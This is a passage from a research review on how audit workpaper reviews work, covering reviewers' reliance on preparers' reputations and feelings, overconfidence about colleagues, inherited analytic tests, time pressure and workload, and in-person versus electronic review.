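The manager can reasonably worry less about the strong senior's file. But the chance of a wrong conclusion has still risen from 5% to 24%, so a manager who signs without asking about the customer is relying too much on the senior. The senior's record is a fair guide to how likely an error was before the manager opened the file, but it doesn't justify giving the warning sign less weight.

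To study reliance, researchers can keep the work the same and change only what reviewers know about the preparer. If the reviews differ, the reviewers have used that knowledge, though they may have been right to. Researchers therefore need a standard for how much reliance the file supports. They can have reviewers rate the same work without a name on it. They can also give reviewers a conclusion that conflicts with the evidence, or a file with deliberately planted errors.

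### Memos with and without names

Tan and Jamal (2001), in *Do auditors objectively evaluate their subordinates' work?*, studied managers and seniors from real audit teams, each of whom the firm had classified as outstanding or average. They paired every manager with one outstanding senior and one average senior, and the seniors wrote memos. The managers rated the quality of the memos twice, first with the seniors' names on them and later without.

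Average managers rated the outstanding seniors' memos more favourably than the average seniors' memos only when they could see the seniors' names. Outstanding managers did not appear susceptible to this effect.

The managers rated the same memos both times, so the writing cannot explain why the average managers' preference disappeared. Those managers had apparently credited the outstanding seniors with quality they could not find in the memos. A manager who does this counts the senior's reputation twice, first as a reason to expect good work and then as if the memo had confirmed it.

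A weakness of the experiment is that every manager rated the named memos first. Managers may have read the memos differently the second time for some reason other than the missing names, such as boredom. But managers who remembered their first ratings or recognised a senior's style would have tended to repeat their preference, so it is striking that the preference disappeared.

Knowing the names did not necessarily make the average managers less accurate. If the outstanding seniors really had written better memos, the managers' first ratings were right. But the managers would still have needed the names to see the difference, so they would be of little help when an outstanding senior writes a poor memo.

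*The Role of Tacit Knowledge in Auditor Expertise and Human Capital Development* cites Tan and Jamal's result on outstanding managers as indirect evidence that supervisors with more practical know-how give less biased evaluations. But outstanding managers may also know more about the technical subject, and so have less need of the author's name. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the researchers could not randomly assign managers to be outstanding.

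*A comparison of auditor and non-auditor performance evaluations* varied a subordinate's past record and current performance against a budget. Auditors and other professionals were equally prone to let the subordinate's reputation bias their evaluations, so audit training apparently does little to prevent this bias.

Since reviewers' opinions can affect appraisals, a reputation may also sustain itself. A senior known as outstanding gets good ratings partly because of that reputation, and one known as average may get too little credit for an excellent memo.

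Reviewers seem to pay more attention to a subordinate's competence than to the client's. Abdolmohammadi and Reinstein (2015), in *Are There Interactive Effects of Subordinate and Client Competence*, studied highly experienced managers, senior managers and partners. Their judgments depended on how competent the subordinate seemed, but not significantly on how competent the client did. The researchers had expected the client's competence to matter more when the subordinate was weak, but the data did not support this.

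Abdolmohammadi and Reinstein suggest that reviewers may have become more sceptical of clients since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened regulation of American auditors. Their experiment does not show that reviewers relied too much on competent subordinates. Some reliance on competence is justified, as in the example of the two seniors, and a difference between the groups cannot show whether reviewers relied on it more than they should have.

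### A warning that increased reliance

Reviewers sometimes learn about a preparer's feelings as well as their ability. Partners often take audit staff to lunch, where a senior might say that the client's controller, who runs its accounting, is delightful or unbearable. Earlier research suggested that such feelings sometimes bias seniors' judgments. One might expect a reviewer who knows about them to correct for the bias.

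Frank and Hoffman (2015), in *How Audit Reviewers Respond to an Audit Preparer's Affective Bias*, found the opposite. Their participants were 119 managers and senior managers from two of the Big Four, the largest international audit firms, averaging more than nine years' experience. They read about 500 words on a manufacturer of electronic components. A competitor had developed a prototype that might be technically superior and would sell for about 20% less, so the manufacturer's inventory might be worth less than its accounts stated. If so, the company would have to write the inventory down, lowering its profit.

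Half of the reviewers saw a senior's conclusion that no write-down was necessary, and the other half saw a proposal to write off $1.2 million. Both conclusions appeared inconsistent with the workpapers.

Within each half, some reviewers also learned that the senior had worked with the controller at another company. The senior who proposed no write-down had really liked the controller, while the one who proposed $1.2 million had found the controller arrogant and extremely unpleasant. The others heard nothing about the senior's feelings. The averages in the table come from *Audit reviews aren't as effective as generally thought*, an American Accounting Association press release about the study.

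| Senior's proposal | Reviewers' average figure, feelings unknown | Reviewers' average figure, feelings known |
|---|---|---|
| No write-down | $119,200 | $42,000 (senior liked the controller) |
| $1.2 million | $183,103 | $357,333 (senior disliked the controller) |

The senior's proposal significantly influenced reviewers who knew about the feelings, but not those who didn't. The uninformed reviewers' figures were more consistent with the evidence.

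As a rough model, suppose each reviewer's figure is a weighted average of the senior's proposal and the reviewer's own reading of the evidence. The two proposals were $1.2 million apart. The uninformed reviewers' averages were $63,903 apart, which implies that they gave the senior's proposal a weight of about 5%. The informed reviewers' averages were $315,333 apart, which implies a weight of about 26%, roughly five times as much but still far from adopting the senior's figure.

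The reviewers probably knew that preparers can be biased. Frank and Hoffman asked 40 other experienced auditors whether a preparer's feelings about a client might lead to an unwarranted judgment. Thirty-eight said there was at least some chance, and 27 put the chance at 50% or more.

Frank and Hoffman explain the result with the "ironic rebound effect", an idea from the psychologist Daniel Wegner. A reviewer who distrusts the $1.2 million figure tries to set it aside, but checking for its influence keeps it in working memory, where it can affect the judgment more. The checking intensifies if the reviewer is unsure how much to discount the figure. Psychologists have similarly found that jurors pay more attention to evidence after a judge tells them to disregard it.

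This may be why reviewers coped better with the slanted memos in Tan and Yip-Ow's experiment, where they relied less on the preparer's conclusion. A reviewer who sees that a memo plays down some evidence can go back to that evidence, but one who hears that a senior dislikes the controller cannot tell how many dollars the dislike has added to the senior's figure.

Another possibility is that reviewers unknowingly picked up the senior's feelings, warming to a controller the senior liked and turning against one the senior disliked. Frank and Hoffman suggest that such feelings could add to the rebound on real audits, but the feelings could also explain much of the experiment's result without any rebound. A reviewer who has turned against the controller might trust the client's valuation less, whatever figure the senior proposed.

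The experiment cannot easily separate the two explanations, because the senior who liked the controller always proposed no write-down and the one who disliked the controller always proposed a large one. Researchers could separate them by having a senior who likes the controller propose $1.2 million. Second-hand liking should then lower the reviewers' figures, while greater reliance on the senior should raise them. Researchers could also tell reviewers about a bias that has nothing to do with people, such as one that comes from having just finished an audit with a huge write-down. A rebound could still occur, but it could not come from reviewers adopting the senior's feelings about the controller.

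Reviewers might also have treated the senior's experience as evidence about the controller. Frank and Hoffman tried to rule this out by setting the earlier contact at a different company and describing the client's staff as competent. The reviewers considered the staff fairly competent and the audit fairly low-risk. A few may still have reasoned that an arrogant controller would be slow to admit that inventory had lost value.

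Under any of these explanations, telling a reviewer that a preparer may be biased is an unreliable safeguard. Hoffman recommends that reviewers who learn of such feelings ask themselves what judgment the preparer would probably have reached from the evidence in the workpapers. This gives reviewers something to do besides trying to ignore a number, but the experiment did not test whether it works.

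### When familiarity helps

Having strangers review each other's work could avoid the bias that comes from knowing the preparer, but an earlier experiment suggests that it would also have a drawback. In *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity*, Asare and McDaniel (1996) compared reviewers of familiar and unfamiliar preparers on a routine task and a complex one.

The researchers counted two types of error. A classification error is a wrong decision about one item in a sample, such as recording a difference as a payment still in the post when the customer is disputing the invoice. A conclusion error is a wrong inference about everything the sample represents, such as accepting the total of customers' debts when the errors in the sample suggest it is too high.

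Reviewers of unfamiliar preparers redid more of the work but did not detect more classification errors. Reviewers of familiar preparers detected more conclusion errors on the complex task, but familiarity made no difference on the routine task.

Surprisingly, reviewers who did the extra work found no more errors. Suppose a preparer has misclassified three of the 60 items in a sample. A reviewer who redoes 10 items at random will come across half an error on average, and one who redoes 20 will come across one. A modest experiment could easily miss a difference of half an error per file. Reviewers may also repeat a preparer's mistake if they redo the item from the same documents.

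Reviewers of familiar preparers did better on the complex task than on the routine one, while reviewers of unfamiliar preparers did worse. Two explanations fit this pattern. Familiarity may have helped on the complex task because reviewers who did less checking had more attention left for the conclusion. They may also have known where the preparer's reasoning tended to go wrong.

In *Reviewing the literature on audit teams*, Cameran, Ditillo and Pettinicchio (2026) say Tan and Jamal's result contradicts that of Favere-Marchesi (2006), who found that teams performed better when the reviewer was familiar with the preparer and the review was followed by a face-to-face discussion. But the studies measured different things. Tan and Jamal had managers rate the quality of memos, whereas Favere-Marchesi, like Asare and McDaniel, looked at how well the review worked. A manager can overrate a familiar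 senior's memo and still know which parts of it to question. Some of the benefit Favere-Marchesi found may also have come from the discussion rather than from familiarity.

### How well auditors know each other's abilities

Reviewers can rely on a preparer to the right degree only if they know how good the preparer is, but auditors tend to overestimate their colleagues.

Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski (2008), in *Can Audit Partners Predict Subordinates' Ability to Detect Errors?*, asked partners to predict whether managers or seniors would detect specific errors, then compared the predictions with what managers and seniors had found in workpapers with seeded errors. The partners were significantly overconfident in their subordinates. They predicted managers' performance more accurately than seniors', and the detection of mechanical errors more accurately than the detection of conceptual ones.

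Partners therefore know least about how well seniors handle faulty reasoning. They were also no better at predicting whether seniors would catch frequent or important errors than rare or minor ones.

A careful reviewer can still rely too much on a preparer whose ability they overestimate. In the example of the two seniors, suppose the strong senior reaches the wrong conclusion in 15% of files, but the manager believes the figure is 5%. Even after weighing the warning sign correctly, the manager would put the chance of a wrong conclusion at 24%, when the true chance would be 51%.

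*Auditors' overconfidence in predicting the technical knowledge of superiors and subordinates* (Han, Jamal and Tan, 2011) reports that auditors are also overconfident when they predict what their superiors know. A senior who overestimates the manager's knowledge may leave a doubtful point for the manager to catch, while the manager assumes that the senior has already dealt with it. *Auditors' self-other agreement on perceived possession of expert attributes* (Abdolmohammadi, 2008) found systematic biases when auditors rated their superiors and subordinates on 11 attributes of expertise, and some auditors also overrated themselves.

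People who work in a team may not know how a teammate will judge a case. Jamal and Tan (2001), in *Can auditors predict the choices made by other auditors?*, matched each manager with a top senior and a mediocre one, and asked all of them to predict other auditors' choices. Managers were no more accurate than either group of seniors at predicting what a particular colleague would choose. On an ambiguous task, however, managers were best at predicting how many managers and seniors would choose each option, followed by the top seniors.

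Auditors thus seem to learn more from experience about how auditors generally behave than about what a particular colleague will do. A manager who says he knows how one senior works may mostly know how seniors work in general.

Feedback can reduce this overconfidence, but which kind helps depends on whether the auditor has worked with the colleague being assessed. *Improving Assessments of Another Auditor's Competence* found that senior auditors start from different reference points for colleagues they know and colleagues they don't. Seniors who had worked with the colleague became less overconfident after learning the colleague's actual results. For those who had not, individual results did not help, but the average results of a group did.

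Firms seldom have such results to share, because they rarely learn of missed errors. A reviewer who finds no errors in a file may even take that as further evidence that the preparer is reliable.

### Inherited tests

Reviewers nearly always work with tests that someone else designed. A recent experiment suggests that this can make people respond less strongly to a warning sign, even when they trust the work no more than they would trust their own.

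In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023) asked 173 auditors in the Netherlands, with an average of 4.5 years' experience, to judge whether a client's reported sales were reasonable. Most received five charts comparing sales with other data. Four fitted the reported growth. The fifth showed a steep fall in measures such as the number of customers and employees, a warning sign of fraud when reported sales are rising.

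Some of the auditors helped develop the charts. They wrote down which data they would use, read how many hours they had supposedly spent on the work, and drew one of the harmless charts themselves. Others were told that a colleague called Sam had made the charts, and some of them also received a memo on how Sam had done it. All the auditors who received charts then saw the same five.

The researchers recorded whether the auditors wanted more testing and, separately, whether they would follow up on the warning sign by testing it, asking management about it, or telling their own manager.

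| Auditors | Number | Wanted more testing | Would pursue the warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped to develop the charts | 35 | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited the charts | 34 | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited the charts with a memo | 70 | 34% | 47% |

Auditors who inherited the charts without a memo were significantly less likely than those who had helped develop them to want more testing. They were also less likely to pursue the warning sign, but that difference was only marginally significant.

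The groups did not differ significantly in how often they noticed the warning sign or how reliable they thought the charts were, so trust in Sam's work does not explain how the auditors who inherited the charts behaved. Li and colleagues argue that these auditors lacked "psychological ownership", the feeling that the test was theirs, and so felt less responsible for what it revealed. These auditors rated their sense of ownership at 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.7 among those who had helped with the charts.

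The auditors in this experiment already had a reason to doubt, and many did nothing about it. This failure differs from over-reliance, where a reviewer trusts the preparer too much and still needs a reason to doubt, although the file may look the same afterwards.

The memo increased the share of auditors who would pursue the warning sign from 21% to 47%. The evidence that it made more auditors want further testing is weaker. That share was 34% with the memo and 26% without it, which Brazel describes as substantially better in NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025), but the difference was not statistically significant in the working paper.

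The reason the memo helped is also uncertain. In the journal version, Li, Brazel and colleagues (2026) attribute its effect to ownership as well. In the working paper, however, ownership did not significantly explain the memo's effect overall, and only auditors with above-average empathy benefited from the memo.

Li and colleagues also gave 34 auditors the underlying data without charts. Of these, 53% would have pursued the warning sign, significantly more than among auditors who inherited the charts without a memo. The group without charts opened the raw data more often than the auditors who had helped to make the charts, and spent about 40% longer on it. A finished product from a colleague or an AI system may save a reviewer time partly by removing the need to work through the evidence.

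### Knowing the preparer or reviewing blind

A firm could remove names from workpapers before review. Average managers then couldn't rate a memo higher because an outstanding senior wrote it, and gossip about the controller would stay out of the file. But reviewers would lose the knowledge of the preparer that helped on Asare and McDaniel's complex task, and they could no longer adjust the depth of review to the preparer's skill. Blind review may be impossible on a small team because the manager knows who tested the inventory.

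Knowing the preparer seems most useful for deciding what to check closely. A manager who knows that a senior tests carefully but draws hasty conclusions can skim the schedules and spend the time on the conclusions. This knowledge does harm when the manager uses it to decide whether the conclusions are right. The risk is higher if the manager could not judge them without knowing who wrote them, as seems to have been true of the average managers in Tan and Jamal's experiment.

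Sharing the preparer's feelings about the controller with reviewers is harder to justify. A preparer's opinion of the controller's manners has little bearing on what the inventory is worth, and reviewers who heard it did worse. If the preparer has seen the controller mislead an auditor, that is evidence and belongs in the workpaper, where every reviewer can weigh it.

Firms could get some of the benefits of both methods by having a reviewer first read the evidence on an important judgment, without the preparer's name or conclusion, and write down a view. The reviewer could then learn who did the work and use that knowledge to choose which questions to ask. None of these experiments tested this sequence, and Tan and Jamal's managers rated the memos with names before rating them without names.

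Doing this for every workpaper would be expensive. A cheaper option is to have a second manager review a few files blind, including some from the most highly regarded seniors, because reviewers are most likely to miss errors by people with good reputations. The firm could then tell the usual reviewers what the second manager found. That would give them individual results for people they know, which is the feedback that made auditors less overconfident about familiar colleagues.

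## What do time pressure and workload do to preparation and review?

Time pressure makes preparers faster but usually less thorough. They tend to cut tests in areas that seem safe, and they pay less attention to signs of fraud. Researchers know much less about how time pressure and workload affect reviewers. In the main experiment, a heavy workload pushed reviewers towards electronic review, but only when the risk of a misstatement was low. Data from real audits also link time pressure to errors, though mostly small ones.

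### Budgets, deadlines and workload

Auditors can run short of time in several ways. A time budget limits the hours a task may take. If a staff auditor has 20 hours to test what a client's customers owe and needs 26, the auditor can still finish the work, but the firm earns less from it and may want an explanation. A deadline sets the date by which the work must be finished, as a planned launch does for an AI developer. Workload strains an auditor who has too many clients at once, even if each client's budget and deadline would be comfortable alone.

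Pietsch and Messier's (2017) review, *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting*, cites the argument that deadlines may threaten quality more than budgets do, because a firm can extend a budget but can seldom move a deadline. Auditors' answers in Kelly, Margheim and Pattison's *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure* partly support this. Seniors reported facing deadline pressure more often than budget pressure over the previous year, and most found it more stressful. Staff auditors reported facing both about equally often.

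*Auditor time budget pressure* (1996) reports that auditors cut corners far more often as time budgets approached levels they saw as unattainable. Auditors may also hide an overrun by leaving hours off their timesheets, so next year's budget is based on fewer hours than the work took.

Auditors' workload peaks because many companies close their books on the same day. Over 90% of Korean companies and over 65% of listed American ones have a December year-end (Heo, Kwon and Tan, 2021, *Auditors’ Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality*). Clients can add to the pressure. In interviews described by Pietsch and Messier, clients' staff said they could influence how auditors behaved by setting earlier deadlines or handing over evidence late.

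### Faster but less thorough

McDaniel (1990), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance*, gave auditors an inventory task under different levels of time pressure. Some used a structured audit programme, with written instructions that closely prescribe the steps, and others used a looser one. Pietsch and Messier report that structure made the auditors more effective, efficient and consistent when pressure was low, and that as pressure rose, auditors using either programme became more efficient but less effective.

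Suppose an auditor finds eight errors in four hours, or two an hour. With only two hours, the same auditor finds six, or three an hour. The firm sees the saved hours immediately but may never learn about the two missed errors.

Psychologists expect performance to improve with a little pressure and get worse with a lot. In Pietsch and Messier's account, mild pressure motivates people to concentrate and work faster. Heavier pressure makes them anxious, and worrying distracts them from the task, so they may use only part of the evidence. This helps if they ignore only irrelevant facts, but they may also miss evidence that should have changed their minds.

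In Glover's 1997 experiment, time pressure made auditors less likely to let irrelevant details weaken their response to relevant evidence, and they worked more efficiently without becoming less effective. But other experiments found that time pressure only did harm. McDaniel argued that even the lowest pressure in auditing is enough to bring out people's best performance, so any more makes their performance worse.

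Time pressure makes auditors less effective, but how much depends on the task. *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness* (Bowrin and King, 2010) reports a field experiment in which 63 public accountants did two audit tasks that differed in complexity. The accountants became less effective as time pressure rose, and their effectiveness fell faster on one task than on the other. A firm that cuts every budget by 10% will therefore lose more on some tasks than on others.

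In theory, complex tasks should suffer at lower levels of pressure, because they leave people with less attention to spare. Bowrin and King's experiment provides only modest support for a general rule about complexity. They did not recruit firms and auditors at random, and they acknowledge that their measure of complexity was imperfect. Any two tasks also differ in ways other than complexity.

### What preparers leave out

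Time pressure can lead preparers to neglect less prominent tasks. In *The effect of time pressure on auditor attention*, Braun (2000) tested auditors on two tasks. The more prominent one was to gather evidence on how often misstatements occurred, and the other was to notice features of the misstatements that might indicate fraud. As Braun had predicted, auditors under time pressure focused on the first at the expense of the second.

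For example, an auditor might find ten small errors and correctly record that they add up to an unimportant amount. But if all ten raised the client's profit and the same employee entered them, the pattern matters more than the total, and a reviewer who receives only the total will find nothing wrong.

Coram, Ng and Woodliff (2004), in *The Effect of Risk Misstatement*, tested whether auditors cut corners selectively. They varied budget pressure and the risk of a misstatement, and measured how likely auditors were to accept doubtful evidence or to test only part of a sample they had selected. Under budget pressure, a higher risk reduced the likelihood of only one of these acts. Pietsch and Messier's summary indicates that this was testing only part of the sample, which auditors seemed to do only when the risk was low.

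The sample size for an account already reflects its risk. An auditor who selects 40 items for a low-risk account but tests only 25 is therefore going below the minimum, even though the auditor may see this as saving time where it matters least. If higher risk does not make auditors less willing to accept doubtful evidence, the high-risk parts of the file are vulnerable too.

*The Effect of Accountability and Time Budgets on Auditors' Testing Strategies* (Asare, Trompeter and Wright, 2000) bears on whether accountability protects audit work from a tight time budget. Auditors received five possible causes of an unexpected rise in a client's gross margin (sales minus the direct cost of what the company sold, as a share of sales) and had to find the actual one. The researchers randomly assigned them to have accountability, a time budget, both or neither.

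| | Accountability | Time budget |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of tests | More | Fewer |
| Number of possible causes tested | More | No effect |
| Tests for each cause | No effect | Fewer |

Auditors who tested more of the possible causes were more likely to find the right one. Under the time budget, auditors ran fewer tests but covered as many causes, so the tests they dropped were apparently the less useful ones in this task. On a real audit, though, auditors also have to establish how large an error is, and one quick test of each possible cause may not be enough for that.

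Asare and colleagues found no evidence that accountability and time budgets changed each other's effects. Accountable auditors with a budget still looked more widely than unaccountable ones, but accountability did not seem to prevent the loss of depth. The accountable auditors also spent more of their tests on possible errors and fewer on innocent explanations, which looks like the caution auditors often show when they expect a review.

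Preparers may also judge their findings more leniently when they are to blame for running late. Pietsch and Messier describe a 2017 study in which Bennett and Hatfield asked auditors to assess weaknesses in a client's controls. Auditors close to a deadline rated the weaknesses as less serious only if they had caused the delay by putting off the tests. After the client said it had fixed the problems, those auditors also checked fewer items and tolerated more errors. A reviewer who knows that the team is behind schedule, but not why, would miss this distinction.

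Warning auditors early that time will be short seems to help. In an inventory experiment by Low and Tan (2011), also in Pietsch and Messier's review, auditors did better if they got this warning during planning, and better still if the researchers also told them to design more effective and efficient procedures. They spent more of their time on tests that met the purpose of the audit, but did not work faster or feel less stressed. Auditors need to know which tests those are, and Low and Tan acknowledge that a warning may not help on a complex task if the auditor lacks the expertise.

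### The thinner evidence on reviewers

The experiments on preparers measured how they did the work, and some also measured whether they reached the right answer. The experiments on reviewers mostly measured what reviewers planned or chose to do. None of these gave reviewers the same seeded errors but different amounts of time and counted the errors they found, which would be the most direct test.

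Bamber and Bylinski (1987), in *The effects of the planning memorandum, time pressure and individual auditor characteristics*, asked audit managers to estimate how long they would need to review workpapers. In some versions of the task, the audit planning memo identified certain areas as critical. The researchers examined whether managers allocated their review time according to the plan, as well as time pressure and differences between managers.

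Estimated hours don't directly measure how well anyone reviews. A manager who plans six hours in October may have only three in February. Even the hours actually spent may be a poor guide, since the reviewers in Asare and McDaniel's experiment who redid more of the work caught no more misclassified items.

In *How Do Audit Workpaper Reviewers Cope with the Conflicting Pressures*, Agoglia, Brazel and colleagues (2010) studied how managers and partners choose between meeting the audit team in person and sending comments through audit software. Reviewers make this choice before they open the file. In a survey, they said that meeting in person was more effective and electronic review was more convenient. The researchers then ran an experiment that varied the reviewers' workload and the risk of a misstatement, and recorded which form of review the reviewers chose.

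A heavy workload made reviewers more likely to choose electronic review when the risk was low, but when it was high they chose to meet in person whatever their workload. Reviewers therefore seem to know that electronic review has drawbacks, and to accept them only where they expect little harm. This is more reassuring than if busy reviewers cut back everywhere.

Reviewing low-risk files electronically works only as well as the risk ratings, however. Suppose a firm rates 80 files as low-risk and 20 as high-risk, and that 5% of the low-risk files and 20% of the high-risk files contain a wrong conclusion. Each group contains four wrong conclusions. The ratings are accurate, since a high-risk file is four times as likely to be wrong, but half of the wrong conclusions are in the low-risk files, which busy reviewers handle electronically.

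Preparers also seem to save time on low-risk areas. The auditors in Coram and colleagues' experiment shortened samples when the risk was low, and Pietsch and Messier describe a 1999 study by Houston in which auditors under fee pressure cut the budgeted hours for low-risk tasks. In a busy month, an area rated low-risk may therefore get a smaller budget, an incomplete sample and an electronic review. Each decision is defensible alone, but each person may be relying on the others to have done the usual amount of work. No experiment has followed one file through all three decisions.

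Electronic reviewers also tend to start with a weaker file, and small losses in preparation and review compound. In an invented example, a preparer normally makes ten errors and the reviewer catches half, leaving five. Under pressure, the preparer makes twelve and the reviewer catches 40%, leaving 7.2. A 20% rise in the preparer's errors and a 20% fall in the reviewer's detection rate therefore leave 44% more errors in the file after review.

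Time pressure may also make supervisors more forgiving of false sign-offs, in which a preparer records a step as complete without having done it. Pietsch and Messier report that supervisors in a 2013 study by Hyatt and Taylor were less likely to report a false sign-off if the preparer had been under high budget pressure. In an earlier study by Hyatt and Prawitt, firms were also less likely to take formal disciplinary action over a reported false sign-off when budget pressure was high. A preparer may deserve less blame if the budget was impossible to meet, but if nobody reports the false sign-off, the firm doesn't find out about the problem with the budget.

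Senior reviewers can face another kind of pressure late in an audit if the client has already announced its results. In *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion*, partners and senior managers were less likely to recommend a correction after such an announcement. The effect disappeared when the client had a strong audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) that was involved in accounting questions and kept in touch with the auditors. This pressure comes more from the public commitment than from lack of time, although the two often occur together in real audits.

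### Errors in published audit reports

Outsiders cannot watch a review, but they can read the audit report, which several levels of the team have checked. Beyer, Draeger and Rapley (2020), in *Audit Engagement Review*, used mistakes in these reports as a sign of weak review. They examined 1,875 reports on 1,148 American companies from a period when new rules had just changed the format, so auditors could not reuse the previous year's text unchanged.

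About 8% of the reports contained an error. Some errors were typos, such as "interal" for "internal". Others, such as a missing audit firm signature, broke the PCAOB's requirements, so the researchers counted them as major.

Errors were more common when auditors finished closer to the filing deadline. On average, they finished about ten days before it. When that gap was one standard deviation shorter, an error was about 15% more likely, which is roughly one more flawed report in every hundred. The study found no difference between the busy season and the rest of the year, but about 90% of the audits took place in the busy season, so there were few others to compare them with.

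A missing signature matters more if it indicates that reviewers also missed something in the accounts, so Beyer and colleagues checked whether the companies later corrected those accounts. Companies with an error in their audit report had roughly three times the odds of an out-of-period adjustment, in which a company corrects an old mistake in its current accounts without reissuing the earlier ones. Audit report errors had no significant link with revisions or restatements, which are more serious corrections.

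Few companies restated their accounts (about 1% of the sample), so the study could easily have missed a link with restatements. Companies also have some discretion over how to classify a correction and have reasons to prefer the least conspicuous kind. But the evidence so far connects careless reports with small misstatements. As Beyer and colleagues acknowledge, a partner who concentrates on the largest risks might miss a typing error and still do a good audit.

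Partners with above-average error rates also had more out-of-period adjustments in their other audits, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). If the result holds, the errors partly reflect a partner's habits, not only temporary circumstances.

### When too many audits coincide

Heo and colleagues could measure workload more directly, because Korean law requires audit firms to publish their fieldwork dates and the hours worked by each rank. They studied 1,016 audits for the 2014 financial year. They classed a firm as busy on any day when more than 20% of its clients had fieldwork under way, and an audit as busy-season if at least 70% of its fieldwork fell in a busy period. These periods typically lasted about three weeks. In the table, "seniors" includes managers, and hours are those worked after year-end.

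| Average per audit | Busy season (671 audits) | Other times (345 audits) |
|---|---|---|
| Days of fieldwork | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Hours by seniors | 305 | 329 |
| Hours by junior auditors | 114 | 111 |
| Hours by review partners | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Accounts with a later correction | 14.8% | 10.1% |

Heo and colleagues found that busy-season audits were about 19% more likely to be followed by a correction, after controlling for differences between the clients. Clients audited in the busy season also had larger discretionary accruals, which researchers often treat as a sign of aggressive accounting. Discretionary accruals are the part of reported profit that depends on accounting estimates and that a statistical model cannot explain.

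The result for corrections disappeared when the researchers counted only material errors. They suggest that the smaller number of cases may have hidden an effect, or that auditors allow some slack only where it will not seriously distort the accounts. About two-thirds of the corrections were material, so the smaller number of cases may not fully explain the change. As with the American audit reports, the evidence for a link is stronger for small errors than for large ones.

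Fatigue is one possible cause. Heo and colleagues estimate that seniors worked about 12.4 hours a day during fieldwork on busy-season audits and about 11.5 on other audits, so long days were normal all year. After adjusting for client size, they also found a clearer difference: seniors spent fewer hours on busy-season audits, while the hours of partners and junior auditors did not change significantly.

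Quality suffered less on busy-season audits when seniors or junior auditors did a larger share of the year-end work, but not when the engagement partner or review partner did. This suggests that more attention from partners cannot easily make up for a shortage of experienced people in the field. Heo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reviewers could not repair a file if the preparer had never recorded the critical evidence. However, we cannot separate preparation from review in the Korean data, because seniors and managers do both.

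Doing more of the work before year-end was also associated with a smaller loss of quality. But firms did not do more early work on the audits that would fall in the busy season, even though they know in advance when it will be.

The experimental evidence on workload is weaker. Perry's (2015) dissertation tested workload pressure with a questionnaire and found trends in the expected direction but no consistently significant effect on judgment. A questionnaire may not reproduce the effects of several weeks of twelve-hour days, and it cannot reproduce a shortage of audit seniors.

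### Did the pressure cause the errors?

Studies of real audits provide stronger evidence that pressure and errors occur together than that one causes the other. If a client keeps poor records, for example, its auditors will probably finish late and its accounts will probably contain mistakes. Because the poor records cause both problems, giving the auditors another week might not remove the mistakes. Researchers can control for the problems they can measure, but not for every disorganised finance department. When Beyer and colleagues studied later corrections, for instance, they adjusted for known weaknesses in a company's controls.

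The Korean comparison has a similar weakness, because audits were not randomly assigned to the busy season. The two groups of clients were alike in size, debt and profitability, which makes the comparison more convincing, but the Big Four did 69% of the busy-season audits and 62% of the others. Heo and colleagues controlled for this difference, though the groups may also have differed in ways not recorded in the data.

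Changes in the law come closest to showing cause and effect in real audits, because neither the auditor nor the client chooses them. Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, studied two rule changes by the Securities and Exchange Commission that brought forward the deadline for companies' annual reports. Earnings quality, meaning how faithfully reported profits reflect a company's performance, fell after the changes, but only where auditors had fewer days between the year-end and their report. It did not fall at companies under the same rules whose auditors already finished early enough to meet the new deadline.

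A general decline in accounting should have affected both groups, so it is hard to explain this pattern that way. The harm was also greater among the smaller companies that the rules covered. Pietsch and Messier add that Lambert and colleagues found benefits from more testing before year-end and from the partner spending a larger share of time at the client. The Korean data support the first finding but not the second. Time with the client may help in a way that hours at head office do not.

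Even this evidence does not fully show that the shorter deadlines caused the damage. The companies that lost days were those whose audits had been slow, and slow audits may have been more vulnerable to other changes in the same years. *Unexpected Consequences*, a study of companies that the faster deadlines did not cover, notes that regulations in 2003 and 2004 both shortened the time available and increased the work, because auditors had to start reporting on companies' internal controls. The extra work may have caused part of the damage.

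The exempt companies also suffered, because their auditors had to divide limited staff between clients and gave less to those without the new deadline. A researcher who treats exempt companies as an unaffected comparison group will therefore underestimate the harm. Similarly, a firm that protects its most urgent audit may only be moving the staff shortage to another client.

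## Which ways of conducting a review work better?

Meeting in person, rather than reviewing electronically, has the strongest support. Preparers who expected an electronic review documented their work less well, and their reviewers often failed to make up for it. Giving preparers review notes promptly, so that they do more in response, is also reasonably well supported. Most other changes have each been tested in only one experiment.

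The table ranks the changes that researchers have studied, from the best supported to the least.

| Change | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the preparer in person | Several experiments with auditors, covering preparers and reviewers | Predates today's remote work |
| Review promptly, and explain notes by what they mean for the conclusion | One experiment, in which preparers found more errors | The wording helped only when the review was prompt |
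| Have reviewers document how they reviewed | One experiment with auditors, who found more errors | Some participants dropped out |
| Give reviewers a memory aid | One experiment with industry specialists | Writing review notes cancelled the benefit |
| Put a senior person in the room | One experiment with students, who found about 70% more errors | Even the better group missed most errors |
| Have reviewers prepare similar work first | The same experiment with students | Helped only with mechanical errors, and only with a senior person present |
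| Coach the preparer | A correlation among audit seniors | Better reviewers may simply coach more |

### Meeting in person or reviewing electronically

Brazel and colleagues found that preparers do better work when they expect to discuss it with the reviewer, as did Payne and colleagues. But a good reviewer might notice that a file contains too little and ask for more, and then the form of the review would matter little in the end.

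Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2009), in *The Effects of Audit Review Format on Review Team Judgments*, tested this by giving each reviewer a file that another auditor had prepared while expecting either an electronic or a face-to-face review. The format the preparer expected affected the reviewer's judgment.

The researchers traced this effect to a gap between the documentation's quality and the reviewer's rating of it. Suppose a memo deserves 5 out of 10. A reviewer who rates it 5 knows to ask for more evidence, but one who rates it 8 will probably rely on it. Reviewers working electronically generally received weaker documentation, whose flaws they had to recognise and make up for, and they often reached worse judgments as a result.

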